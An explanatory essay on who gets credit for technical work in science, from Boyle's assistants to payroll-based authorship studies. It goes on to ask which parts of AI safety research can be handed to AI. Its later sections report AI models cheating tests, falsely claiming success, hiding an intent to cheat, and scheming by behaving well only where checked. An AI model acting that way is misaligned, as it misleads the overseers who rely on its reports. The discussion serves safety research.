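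The redesign of the program seems to have made most of the difference. Once DeepMind had published it, others could reproduce the result from public data. *OpenProteinSet* describes a retrained copy that scored 73.8 on 90 test targets, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold2. The copy wasn't fully independent, because part of its training data came from AlphaFold2's own predictions. DeepMind also needed a great deal of computing power and large collections of protein sequences that other biologists had built up.

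The main limit on progress therefore shifted from the number of known structures to the design of the method. In 1971 the archive held seven structures, too few for any method of this kind to work. By 2018 it held most of the useful examples, and another thousand crystallographers would probably have brought the breakthrough forward much less than one better design did. In the archive's early decades, more crystallographers would have helped more than a better design, although nobody then knew what the structures would be used for.

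Laboratory work may still limit progress on proteins that the archive covers poorly, such as those that switch between two different shapes. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, argue that when AlphaFold2 predicts the second shape correctly, it relies on structures in its training data. A companion study, *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, found all of its switching proteins in the training data of an open copy of AlphaFold2. To predict both shapes of a switching protein that nobody has studied, biologists may first have to determine the structures of many more such proteins in the laboratory.

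## Who gets the credit for technical work?

In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2. The program learned from the results of tens of thousands of structural biologists, who are named in the Protein Data Bank. The technicians who helped grow their crystals may not be named even there.

*The Invisible Technician* (Shapin, 1989) describes the same kind of omission in early experimental science. Robert Boyle, who studied gases with an air pump in 17th-century England, paid assistants to run the pump and carry out experiments but rarely named them. They appear in his reports mainly when something went wrong, such as a vessel breaking. Blaming a careless assistant explained the failure without casting doubt on the method.

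Shapin traced this to social rank. Readers trusted a gentleman's word because they thought him independent, but they did not think a paid servant, who acted on orders, could vouch for a fact. They therefore regarded Boyle's work as knowledge and an assistant's work as skill.

Denis Papin, a Frenchman who worked for Boyle, is the best-known exception. According to the magazine Chemistry World, Boyle admitted in the preface to a 1680 book that Papin had designed and built the instruments, organized the experiments, recorded the measurements and done most of the interpretation. Papin was still not named as a coauthor, though he had supplied much of the research judgment as well as the labor, so the title page is a poor guide to who did the thinking. He was not a typical assistant, since he had trained as a physician and later became known for his own inventions. Historians know about his share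 only because Boyle wrote it down, and they can't tell how many of the unnamed assistants did as much.

### Payroll records from 9,778 teams

Publication databases list only authors, so they can't show who worked on a paper without being named. *Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) instead uses payroll records from 20 American universities, which record the grants that paid each person's wages. It defines a team as a principal investigator (PI) and everyone paid from that PI's grants between 2013 and 2016, which gives 128,859 people in 9,778 teams. It links these teams to 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents from 2014 to 2016 that acknowledged a team's grants or had a team member as an author or inventor.

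The "ever-author" rate is the share of people named on at least one of these articles or patents. The last column of the table is each group's size multiplied by its rate.

| Job | Share of workforce | Ever an author | Women | Men | Share of all ever-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 14.85% | 45.70% | 41.25% | 48.86% | 40% |
| Postdocs | 8.63% | 25.17% | 22.35% | 27.31% | 13% |
| Graduate students | 24.15% | 18.69% | 14.97% | 21.37% | 27% |
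| Research staff | 35.41% | 8.63% | 6.59% | 11.01% | 18% |
| Undergraduates | 16.96% | 2.61% | 2.22% | 3.10% | 3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 16.97% | 12.15% | 21.17% | 100% |

Research staff, the category closest to technical staff, were the largest group. About 41,700 of the roughly 45,600 research staff do not appear on any article or patent in the data. These head counts give a rough idea of who puts in the hours of research, but not of what another technician would add or what limits the pace of research.

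Ross and colleagues also calculated an attribution rate, the chance that a team member is named on a given article or patent from the team. They counted each pairing of a member with a document as a potential authorship. People outside the faculty were included only if the team had employed them in the previous year. For example, a team of ten with five papers would have 50 potential authorships, and if each paper listed three members, the rate would be 15 out of 50, or 30%. The actual rate was 3.2%, weighted so that each person counted equally.

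### Unnamed or uncredited?

The rate is so low largely because the pairs include people who had nothing to do with the paper. The data contain 17.9 million potential authorships for articles, or about 450 per article, far more than the number of people who could have worked on most of them. A payroll entry shows that somebody charged time to a grant, but not what they did. A technician might have spent the year on an experiment that failed, or on a paper that came out in 2017. Others may appear in the acknowledgments, which the rate doesn't count.

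More than half the faculty never appear as authors either, probably because the three-year window is too short or the name matching misses some authors, not because universities routinely deny professors credit. The 8.63% figure for research staff is therefore more useful for comparing them with people in other jobs than for measuring how often they are denied credit. The records also omit unpaid work and anyone not paid from a grant, which may include technicians who run equipment for a whole university.

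Ross and colleagues also surveyed scientists. Of the 2,660 who replied, 43% of the women and 38% of the men said they had been left off a paper to which they had contributed. Among the 871 who gave a reason, a little under half thought others had underestimated their work, but nearly a third agreed that it hadn't justified authorship. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The invitations went only to scientists who had already published, so the survey leaves out technicians who have never been authors.

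In the payroll data, women receive less credit than men in similar positions. Women were nine percentage points less likely than men ever to be named as an author, partly because 48% of the women were research staff, compared with 29% of the men. With the same mix of jobs, the gap would be about five points. When Ross and colleagues compared people on the same team and adjusted for job title and days worked, women were 13% less likely than men to be named on a given article and 58% less likely to be named on a patent. For articles, that is a difference of about 0.4 percentage points on a base of 3.2%. The gap was larger for highly cited articles, reaching 20% for those with 25 citations.

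Job title makes a larger difference than gender. A man on the research staff was about a quarter as likely to be an author as a woman on the faculty. The gender gap is better evidence of unfair credit, though, because it is measured between people with the same job title, whereas professors and research staff are supposed to do different work.

### Who may be an author

Many of the scientists in the survey complained that the rules of authorship were unclear and that senior researchers decided who qualified. Some institutions have had clear rules. *Keeping the culture alive* (Tansey, 2008) describes one from Britain's National Institute for Medical Research. In 1940 its director, Henry Dale, ruled that unqualified assistants who made "measurements and manipulations to order" could not be authors, because they could not take responsibility for planning the research. He made an exception for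 assistants who had invented equipment or improved a technique.

Dale's phrase nearly defines routine labor, but he applied it to a class of people, regardless of what each had done on a particular project. In the early 1960s a technician named Alan Brownstone made a new preparation of deoxyuridine, a compound related to the building blocks of DNA, and wrote a paper about it for *Nature*. Dale's successor withheld permission until Brownstone's supervisor, Rosalind Pitt-Rivers, convinced him that Brownstone had done all the work. The institute then allowed technicians to be authors if they could give a talk on the subject.

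The biologist Peter Medawar became director in 1962 and took a more relaxed view of rank. One technician remembered that papers eventually listed all participants alphabetically, so Brownstone was often first and received the letters from university libraries. Anyone relying on author lists would conclude that technicians began contributing to the institute's research in the 1960s, though they had worked there since it opened.

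Most medical journals now follow the guidelines of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Longwoods' *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, a publisher's version of them, lists four conditions, and an author must meet them all. She must have contributed substantially to the design of the study or to collecting, analyzing or interpreting the data. She must also have drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for its accuracy. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* explains that authorship brings responsibility as well as credit, as Dale also argued.

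A technician who collects the data can meet the first condition but not the second unless somebody shows her the draft. The committee wants everyone who meets the first condition to have a chance to meet the second, but in practice that depends on the principal investigator. Other rules give technical work less weight. The Royal Society of Chemistry tells its authors to balance intellectual contributions against "the collection of data and other routine work". A psychiatry journal's 2011 policy, *Authorship and Contributorship*, put people who gave "purely technical help" in the acknowledgments. But acknowledgments are voluntary and have few written rules, according to *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements*, a 2026 study of medical reviews.

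### Contributor roles and the Matthew effect

The CRediT list of roles lets a journal credit one person for the investigation and another for the conceptualization, without implying that both designed the study. But some roles are very broad. *Evolution and adoption of contributor role ontologies and taxonomies* gives the example of burning prairies for studies of plant restoration, work that may require a special certificate and safety measures but counts only as "investigation" under CRediT. Journals also usually print these roles only for authors. McLaren and Dent (2021), in *Quantifying the contributions technicians make to research*, propose a simple framework for recording technicians' work, because research groups and disciplines credit it inconsistently.

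Becoming an author doesn't guarantee much recognition either, because famous scientists tend to get more than their share of the credit for joint papers. Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. He drew on interviews in which Nobel laureates said they got too much of the credit for papers written with less famous colleagues. A PI also appears on many papers from the same laboratory, while each technician may appear on only one or two, so readers learn the PI's name and forget the others, even when the author lists are accurate.

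### People who write code

The repositories where programmers usually store code provide a separate record of who did technical work, because they log every change and the account that made it. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) used a trained model to match these accounts to the listed authors on 19,900 papers. About 70% of first authors had contributed code, compared with 8% of last authors. In 5,694 of the papers (28.6%), at least one code contributor did not match any author.

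That figure probably overstates the number of people denied authorship. Brown and colleagues checked 200 of the unmatched contributors by hand and found that 39% were probably not authors. Another 30.5% were probably authors the model had missed, and the rest were unclear. Most of the likely non-authors had also done little of the work. Three quarters had made less than about 11% of the changes in the repository, and some had only edited the documentation.

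Brown and colleagues also found that people who contributed code to all their papers had an h-index 62% lower than those who contributed to none, after adjusting for their number of papers. A scientist has an h-index of 10 if ten of her papers have at least ten citations each. Students write much of the code, and their papers have had less time to collect citations, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that careers suffer when scientists spend time on software. Among people who were usually first authors, the difference was only 22%.

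### Recognition for technicians

Jean Purdy trained as a nurse and worked as a technician with Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who developed in vitro fertilization. Edwards wrote that he regarded her "as an equal contributor to Patrick Steptoe and myself", and his papers, made public in 2019, show that he tried for years to get her proper recognition. The physicist Athene Donald, who tells the story in a 2026 article for the Royal Society, notes that Edwards received a Nobel Prize in 2010 and that the citation discussed Steptoe but not Purdy. Both had died by then and could not have shared the prize. Her case also shows that a PI who wants to credit a technician may not be able to persuade anyone else.

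British institutions have since tried to give technicians more credit. In 2017 the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, with support from the Science Council, launched the Technician Commitment, whose members promise to improve the visibility, recognition, careers and long-term supply of technicians. It had more than 150 signatories and supporters by June 2026, according to RLUK (2026), an association of research libraries. The Royal Society (2021) became a supporter and stated that technicians could be authors or contributors in all its journals.

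The Royal Society also gives the Hauksbee Award, named after Isaac Newton's laboratory assistant Francis Hauksbee, for work done mostly behind the scenes. More than 100 technicians shared it in 2023, as Esposito (2023) reports in *Technicians Awarded the Royal Society's Hauksbee Award*. In 2025 it went to the team that prepares science demonstrations at the Royal Institution (Royal Institution, 2025).

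There is little evidence that any of this has increased the number of technicians named as authors on papers. The Technician Commitment's *Inception to Impact*, the scheme's own report on its first seven years, describes a change of culture and millions of pounds of new funding, but neither shows that more technicians are being named. The University of Glasgow's *Authorship guidance for technical staff* (2024) welcomes an increase in recognition on publications but gives no numbers. The University of York's *Celebrating Technicians as Co-authors on Research Papers* (2026) counts over 30 chemistry papers with technical coauthors in the past year, but has no earlier figure for comparison.

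Technicians disagree about whether they get more credit than they used to. Laurence Dawkins-Hall, a technician at the University of Leicester, told Chemistry World that principal investigators were more likely to credit him in the 1990s and early 2000s, when more technicians worked inside research groups. Dan Lester at the University of Warwick said that colleagues had become much more willing to include him since 2017. But he also moved from a departmental job to a specialist facility that year, so the new scheme may not be the reason.

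*Authorship & Acknowledgement of Technicians Survey Results* (Harikae, 2023) reports replies from 119 technicians at Imperial College London, 18% of those invited. Of those who had been authors, 80% hadn't needed to ask. Several others thought they had deserved authorship but received only an acknowledgment, and one pointed out that nobody indexes acknowledgments. There was no earlier survey to compare with, so the results can't show a trend. Brown and colleagues have data over time, though on code contributors rather than British technicians in particular, and found that the average number of contributors per paper who weren't matched to an author had stayed about the same.

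The John Innes Centre, a plant science institute in Norwich, has promised to count its technical authors every year. These counts would be more useful alongside payroll records like those in the American study, because the number of technical authors can also rise when an institute hires more technicians.

### Measuring a team by its author list

Missing names affect many of the measurements metascientists make. Zhang and colleagues used the names on papers to count the members of professors' research groups. In the American payroll data, a search for names on papers and patents would have found only about 17% of people over three years, and 9% of research staff. A group that looks small and productive may just leave more of its workers off its papers.

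The same problem affects the L ratio, the share of authors with a leading role. A paper with four leaders among ten authors has a ratio of 0.4. If its author list also included the five technicians who ran the experiments, the ratio would fall to about 0.27, and the team would seem much more hierarchical.

Whether papers list technicians as authors also affects counts of who produces the most. Suppose a PI publishes ten papers, and five technicians each run the experiments for two of them. If the papers list only the PI, one person appears to have produced everything, whatever the technicians did. If they also list the technicians, the PI has 10 of the 20 authorships. Neither count measures what each person contributed, and the PI may still have been much harder to replace if the technicians did only routine work.

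## Which parts of AI safety research are hard to check?

A principal investigator can hand an experiment to a technician because she can usually tell whether it went well. This is part of what makes such work routine. AI companies now want to hand much of their safety research to AI systems, which can do far more of it than any team of technicians. Doing so is much less risky where someone can tell good results from bad ones.

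The problem is most serious in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A mistake there could lead a company to release a dangerous system that it believes is safe.

### Seven kinds of safety work

Most of the examples in the table come from two works that discuss in detail which safety tasks are hard to check. The examples for labeling and replication are illustrations. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about handing alignment research to AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, are more worried in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). "Scheming" means an AI system's hidden pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend.

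| Kind of work | Example | How someone could check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Write simulated situations that tempt a model to misbehave | Try the test on models with known faults |
| Training and probing models | Train a model to write insecure code, then see whether it behaves badly in other ways | Repeat the experiment, or vary it |
| Labeling data | Read 1,000 chatbot answers and mark the ones that contain a lie | Have a second person mark the same answers |
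| Replicating results | Repeat the insecure-code experiment on another company's model | Compare the result with the original |
| Modeling threats | Work out how training might give a model goals of its own | Mostly by argument |
| Choosing what to measure | Decide whether an honesty test predicts how honest a model will be in ordinary use | Partly by experiment, partly by argument |
| Judging whether a system is safe | Combine all the evidence into a probability that a new model is scheming | No complete check before release |

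Labeling and replication are closest to routine labor, and judging safety is furthest from it. Building tests is harder to place. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. AI agents can make thousands of attempts, but someone has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to set up each situation, and how to interpret and report each transcript. Even a bad file name can undermine a test. If an agent calls its test "scheming_test.py", the model being tested may see the name and behave better than it otherwise would.

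Neither work estimates how many hours researchers spend on each kind of task, so the breakdown can't show how much of the field's time is routine.

### Which skills are scarce?

Surveys of employers are better evidence about what limits the field's pace. In late 2025, MATS, which runs a research fellowship for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said many talented junior researchers want to join, but there are too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, so even well-funded organizations can't grow quickly. MATS called research taste perhaps the "most essential and elusive" skill to develop.

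Haeussler and Sauermann could not tell from contribution statements whether a PI can direct a larger team with little extra effort or holds it back. The interviews suggest that a lack of senior attention holds AI safety teams back.

Employers still mostly want what MATS calls "Iterators", who quickly run experiments within an established line of research. But most of the technical organizations expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the execution. They also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. Experienced engineers already get more out of AI coding tools than beginners, because they notice badly designed code that beginners often accept and someone has to rewrite later.

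Other surveys have mostly similar findings. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers struggle to find people who can lead work independently. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the published evidence, also reports a shortage of research managers and security experts. It projects that 2,000–2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026, although many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The review relies partly on the MATS and BlueDot interviews, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* uses a different kind of evidence and also found that AI labs particularly want information security skills.

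By contrast, the 38 leaders surveyed in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) said the hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Research taste isn't on this list, probably because the survey covered all kinds of jobs, not just research.

All of these sources except the job advertisements depend on employers' impressions. The shortage of senior people also doesn't prove that judgment is harder to learn than execution, since any young, fast-growing field would have one. But it does suggest that another hundred junior researchers would add less than their number implies unless someone could supervise them.

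### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, including much of the work that makes AI more capable, they only have to check whether a number went up, such as a model's score at predicting internet text. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the other data and what else it predicts. These questions are less clear-cut, but scientists have a good record of eventually agreeing on the answers.

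People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, because they can't rely on experiments or mathematical proof. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where intelligent people have disagreed for a very long time.

A lot of alignment research is normal science by this standard, and Carlsmith calls it **empirical alignment research**. In 2025 Betley and colleagues ran the insecure-code experiment from the table and found that the models did become misaligned in other ways. Baker and colleagues trained a model not to write down its intention to cheat, and found that it kept cheating but hid the intention. Anyone who doubts how such a result is interpreted can run another experiment.

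Other alignment work is conceptual, such as defining what it means for a system to be an agent, describing new threats, or designing a way to control AI systems that don't exist yet. Conceptual questions can later become testable. In 2018, researchers could do little more than argue about whether debates between AI systems would help people judge difficult questions, but now they can test this on real models.

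Empirical alignment research has some advantages over biology. A neuroscientist can observe only a small part of a living brain, whereas an AI researcher can read every number inside a model, change some of them and run the model again. Experiments run at computer speed, and many need less computing power than research on making models more capable. This could change if researchers had to repeat the stage of training that uses the most computing power many times, for example to find out whether that stage causes scheming.

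Before Carlsmith, adamShimi (2021) divided the field in roughly the same way in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, and argued that it needed both conceptual and applied work but that applied work had grown much faster. Applied researchers could use skills that universities teach and publish at machine learning conferences, which almost never accepted conceptual papers. If the imbalance has lasted, companies that want to automate conceptual work will have fewer good examples to train AI systems on and fewer experts to grade the results.

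Carlsmith bases his case on the past record of each kind of research, which he describes but doesn't measure. The record of normal science is also uneven. When one of the cancer replications failed, the replicators and their reviewers could not settle whether the choice of cell lines had caused the failure. But Carlsmith's claim is only comparative, and the cancer researchers do seem to have had more ways to settle their dispute than philosophers usually have.

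### Carlsmith's plan

Carlsmith wants AI systems that can safely do every thinking task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls such a system an "alignment MVP", for "minimum viable product", a term the alignment researcher Jan Leike used in 2022. It wouldn't have to be superintelligent (far more capable than any human), but it could help people work out how to make a superintelligent system safe, which they might not manage alone or in time.

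His plan has three steps:

1. Automate empirical alignment research, where people can check the results fairly well.
2. Use this labor to run a huge number of experiments on ways of checking AI systems' work.
3. Use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual research, and so to automate that too.

Some of the experiments in the second step would test how well people can judge research with AI help. For example, a company could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. For conceptual work, researchers could write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find people who miss the mistakes, and test whether AI assistance helps those people notice them.

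Other experiments would study the AI system itself. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. This inference fails if the model is scheming, because it might behave well wherever people can check and badly elsewhere. Carlsmith therefore also wants a great deal of research on detecting scheming, including by examining models' internals.

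Carlsmith argues that people could build an AI that does conceptual research without first doing that research, just as a company could build an AI physicist without doing much physics. He concedes that somebody would still have to judge whether the evidence shows that the new system is safe, which is partly a conceptual task. He is "cautiously optimistic" that people could do enough of this work themselves.

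In the earlier example of a 1,000-hour project, faster routine work left the 100 hours of judgment unchanged, which soon limited the speedup. Carlsmith is betting that in alignment research, enough fast routine work can also reduce the effort that judgment takes. This could fail for several reasons besides scheming. For example, AI companies may not set aside enough computing power, staff or time, particularly if AI systems are also speeding up the research that makes AI more capable.

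### How long a neurotransmitter lasts

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had tried to look up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb small neurotransmitters, the chemicals they use to signal to one another. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The commenter thought the shorter figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical cleared from the gap between two cells and assuming that cells had reabsorbed it, when it had more likely drifted out of the gap.

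Someone who trusted only experiments might never discover this. She would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers and conclude that biology is messy. To solve the puzzle, she would have to question whether one of the experiments measured what it was supposed to. The reader expected some empirical alignment studies to contain the same kind of mistake, though nobody knows yet which ones.

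Carlsmith agrees that normal science takes a lot of conceptual thinking, but he defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it rather than by the thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Likewise, if an AI suggested that the neurotransmitter had drifted away, biologists could probably find an experiment to test the idea.

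The reader answered that this works only for ideas the AI proposes. Suppose a scientist asks an AI whether a paper is missing anything important. She can usually check anything the AI names, but if it says the paper looks fine, she can't confirm that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought that companies face much the same difficulty when they ask an AI for a better language model design, so they have strong commercial reasons to overcome it.

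The exchange narrowed the disagreement but exposed a weakness in the plan. Its first step requires people to check empirical research, and they are much better at checking what a study contains than at noticing what it leaves out. Carlsmith's idea of planting mistakes might help. Researchers could remove a key idea from a paper and count how often an AI system notices the gap, although they can remove only ideas that somebody has already had.

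### A wrong answer without any scheming

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of plan could end in disaster even if none of the AI systems is scheming. They imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Agent 0 and human researchers study whether Agent 1 is safe. Agent 1 then helps them study Agent 2, and so on. At each stage the team produces an **overall safety assessment**, which estimates the probability that the next agent is scheming.

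They assume that Agent 0 is not scheming. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because the team would then at least know it had failed. They worry about an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong.

AI safety research involves several kinds of tasks. Some are well-specified, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and experts agree on whether the result is right. Others have no clear criteria for success, but a few of these are still easy to judge. For example, nobody can fully define what a bus looks like, but almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. The dangerous tasks are **fuzzy tasks**, which have no clear criteria and which human judges systematically get wrong.

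It is hard to check whether researchers have chosen the right things to measure, because directly testing whether a very capable AI system would cause serious harm would mean giving it the chance to do so. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal. It is also hard to check whether they have combined the results into a sound overall assessment, and whether they have chosen the right lines of research to give more resources.

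Human scientists get fuzzy tasks wrong too. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. They gave up the idea only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. Physics advanced anyway because later work corrected earlier errors.

Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment researchers can count on this. If a company releases a dangerous system because of a bad assessment, the system may do harm before anyone corrects the mistake. A company that misjudges how to make its model more capable usually gets a disappointing model and can try again. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the institute's alignment team, suggests that a lack of tasks whose outcomes give safe feedback could make alignment research harder to automate. Researchers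 get some safe feedback from weaker models, whose failures do less harm, but methods that work on those models may fail on stronger ones.

### Why reviewers may miss an AI's errors

Human researchers also make mistakes that nobody catches, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why AI would make the problem worse.

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an untrained system makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. If training removes 90% of the errors they can catch and none of the others, 28 errors remain. Reviewers would miss 20 of these, so the share they miss rises from 20% to 71%. A reviewer who used to find 80 errors now finds 8 and may well conclude that the work is reliable. Training could also increase the number of hidden errors if it rewards the system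 for making weak work look convincing.

Reviewers know from experience where a colleague or student is likely to go wrong, but an AI system may make mistakes elsewhere, such as using a file name that gives away a test. Models can also recognize the author of a text from subtle clues, so one model might recognize the purpose of a test written by another in ways that no human reviewer would think to check.

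The solution to aligning a superintelligent system might depend on concepts that humans don't have, or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. Reviewers could not follow such an argument well enough to find an error in it. This problem applies mainly to later, more capable systems.

Copies of one model have the same training and weights (the numbers that store what it learned), while human researchers have studied in different places and read different books. If one copy has a blind spot, the others probably have it too, and a copy that checks their work may have it as well.

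AI agents also produce research faster than people can read it, which pressures reviewers to hurry. And if agents begin to choose what to measure, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it. So far people have mostly chosen the measures, as when Anthropic had AI agents improve a score that human researchers had defined.

The evidence that these problems already exist is mixed. Models sometimes pass off failed work as finished. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But evaluators caught this cheating, so the figures don't measure how many errors go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues argue only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research, and they don't measure whether it does. Developers can also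 record and rerun everything an agent does, which they can't do with a human researcher.

### Ten studies with one flaw

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even when the studies behind it are sound and researchers report their uncertainty honestly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Together they seem to make scheming very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, for example that a model acts like one of the characters it learned about in training, they may all fail at once if that theory is wrong.

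The table illustrates this effect with invented numbers. Each study concludes either "scheming" or "not scheming" and has a 10% chance of being wrong, whichever is true. In the "independent" column, an error in one study does not change the chance of an error in another. In the "fully shared" column, all ten studies rely on the same assumption, so they are either all right or all wrong. In the "half shared" column, there is a 5% chance that a common flaw makes all ten wrong. Otherwise they err independently, at a rate that keeps each study's overall chance of being wrong at 10%.

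| | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given study is wrong | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of wrong studies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all ten are right | 35% | 55% | 90% |
| Chance that five or more are wrong | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 10% |

People often run several studies so that some will be right even if others are wrong. This doesn't work when the studies share errors, because they tend to be wrong together. Shared errors don't change how many studies are wrong on average, and they make it more likely that all ten are right, which would help if a single wrong study made the whole assessment fail.

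Now suppose that the team starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent is scheming or not, and that all ten studies conclude "not scheming". A study with a 10% error rate is nine times as likely to reach that conclusion when it is true as when it is false. If the errors are independent, each study therefore multiplies the odds by nine:

odds against scheming = 9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion to 1

If the errors are fully shared, the ten studies provide no more evidence than one. The odds that the agent is not scheming are then only 9 to 1, which leaves a 10% chance that it is. With half-shared errors the chance is still about 8%, so even a moderate overlap removes nearly all of the apparent certainty. A team that wrongly treated the studies as independent would be far too confident, even though each study's stated error rate was correct.

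With the same numbers and fully shared errors, ten more studies based on the same assumption would leave the chance of scheming at 10%. One study of the same quality with errors independent of the others' would reduce it to about 1.2%. Running ten more similar studies may be routine, but to design the independent one, someone has to notice the shared assumption and think of a way around it.

Nobody knows exactly how much the errors in different papers overlap. A bias shared by two papers' authors is harder to spot than a shared technique. The overlap can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

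The team could have fewer overlaps to consider if it asked an agent to pick a few key papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems sometimes draw a network showing how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this method could help, although the network can include only connections somebody has noticed.

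### Generalization and scalable oversight

Human approval is an unreliable guide on fuzzy tasks, so Bowkis and colleagues think developers need another way to train AI systems to do them well. They discuss two possible methods.

**Generalization** means training a system on tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks that are hard to check. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it also learns to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also need to judge the new experiment to know whether the skill has carried over, and such experiments are hard to judge in the first place.

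Some AI developers hope that training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will make systems good at everything else. AI systems already write well, even though good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can easily judge writing, so developers could train on their judgments directly. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence of how systems will do on tasks that people judge badly. To rely on generalization, developers would need either a much better theory of it or a better way to evaluate fuzzy work.

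**Scalable oversight** aims to provide that better evaluation by using AI to help people judge AI. A common approach breaks a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until they reach a small point that the rest of the argument depends on, and a person judges only that point.

Breaking the question into smaller ones may not work for a safety assessment, because some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. Experts may disagree, for example, about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research. Existing methods also mostly assume that combining the answers is simple, as it is when each step of an argument follows logically from the last.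 In a safety assessment the answers are probabilities with overlapping errors, so a team could judge every part correctly and still combine them into the wrong overall answer.

Carlsmith's plan relies on the same two remedies, and he is also unsure how much they will help. He is more hopeful partly because he wants to evaluate research at the level of top human experts, not far beyond it. He also expects empirical alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident of that, because even tasks that look well-specified contain small decisions that can affect the final assessment.

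Experiments could settle some of this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether beginners with AI help can reach experts' answers on tasks that are hard for beginners but easy for experts. Researchers could also hide errors in a set of papers and see whether reviewers with AI assistance find them. Or they could give agents the notes and code from a finished project that is too recent to be in their training data, and compare how humans and agents continue it. All these tests need a known answer, so they leave out questions that experts also get wrong.

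A reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* asked how its account of research allows for serendipity. Tests based on finished projects are especially poor at measuring serendipity because they give an agent credit for finding what the original researchers found. Jocelyn Bell would have received no credit for discovering pulsars if someone had graded her work against a finished list of quasars.

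## How well do AI agents do on a well-specified safety problem?

Carlsmith's plan starts with the safety research that people can check fairly well. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a trial on a problem that is even easier to check because a computer can score the results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6. In five days the agents did far better than two of the researchers had done in seven.

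### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this, researchers let a small AI model stand in for the person and a larger one for the more capable system. The small model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and the large model learns from the labels. If the large model only copied the small one, it would repeat the mistakes. Researchers hope it will also use what it learned in earlier training and outperform the small model.

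EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, describes the method, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers first train the weak teacher on a task, then train the strong student on the teacher's answers. They also train a second copy of the student on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. The score compares all three:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

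Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the fully supervised student gets 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and gets 65% has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, so it scores 0.25. A score of 1 means the student did as well as the fully supervised one despite the teacher's mistakes, and a score below 0 means it did worse than its teacher.

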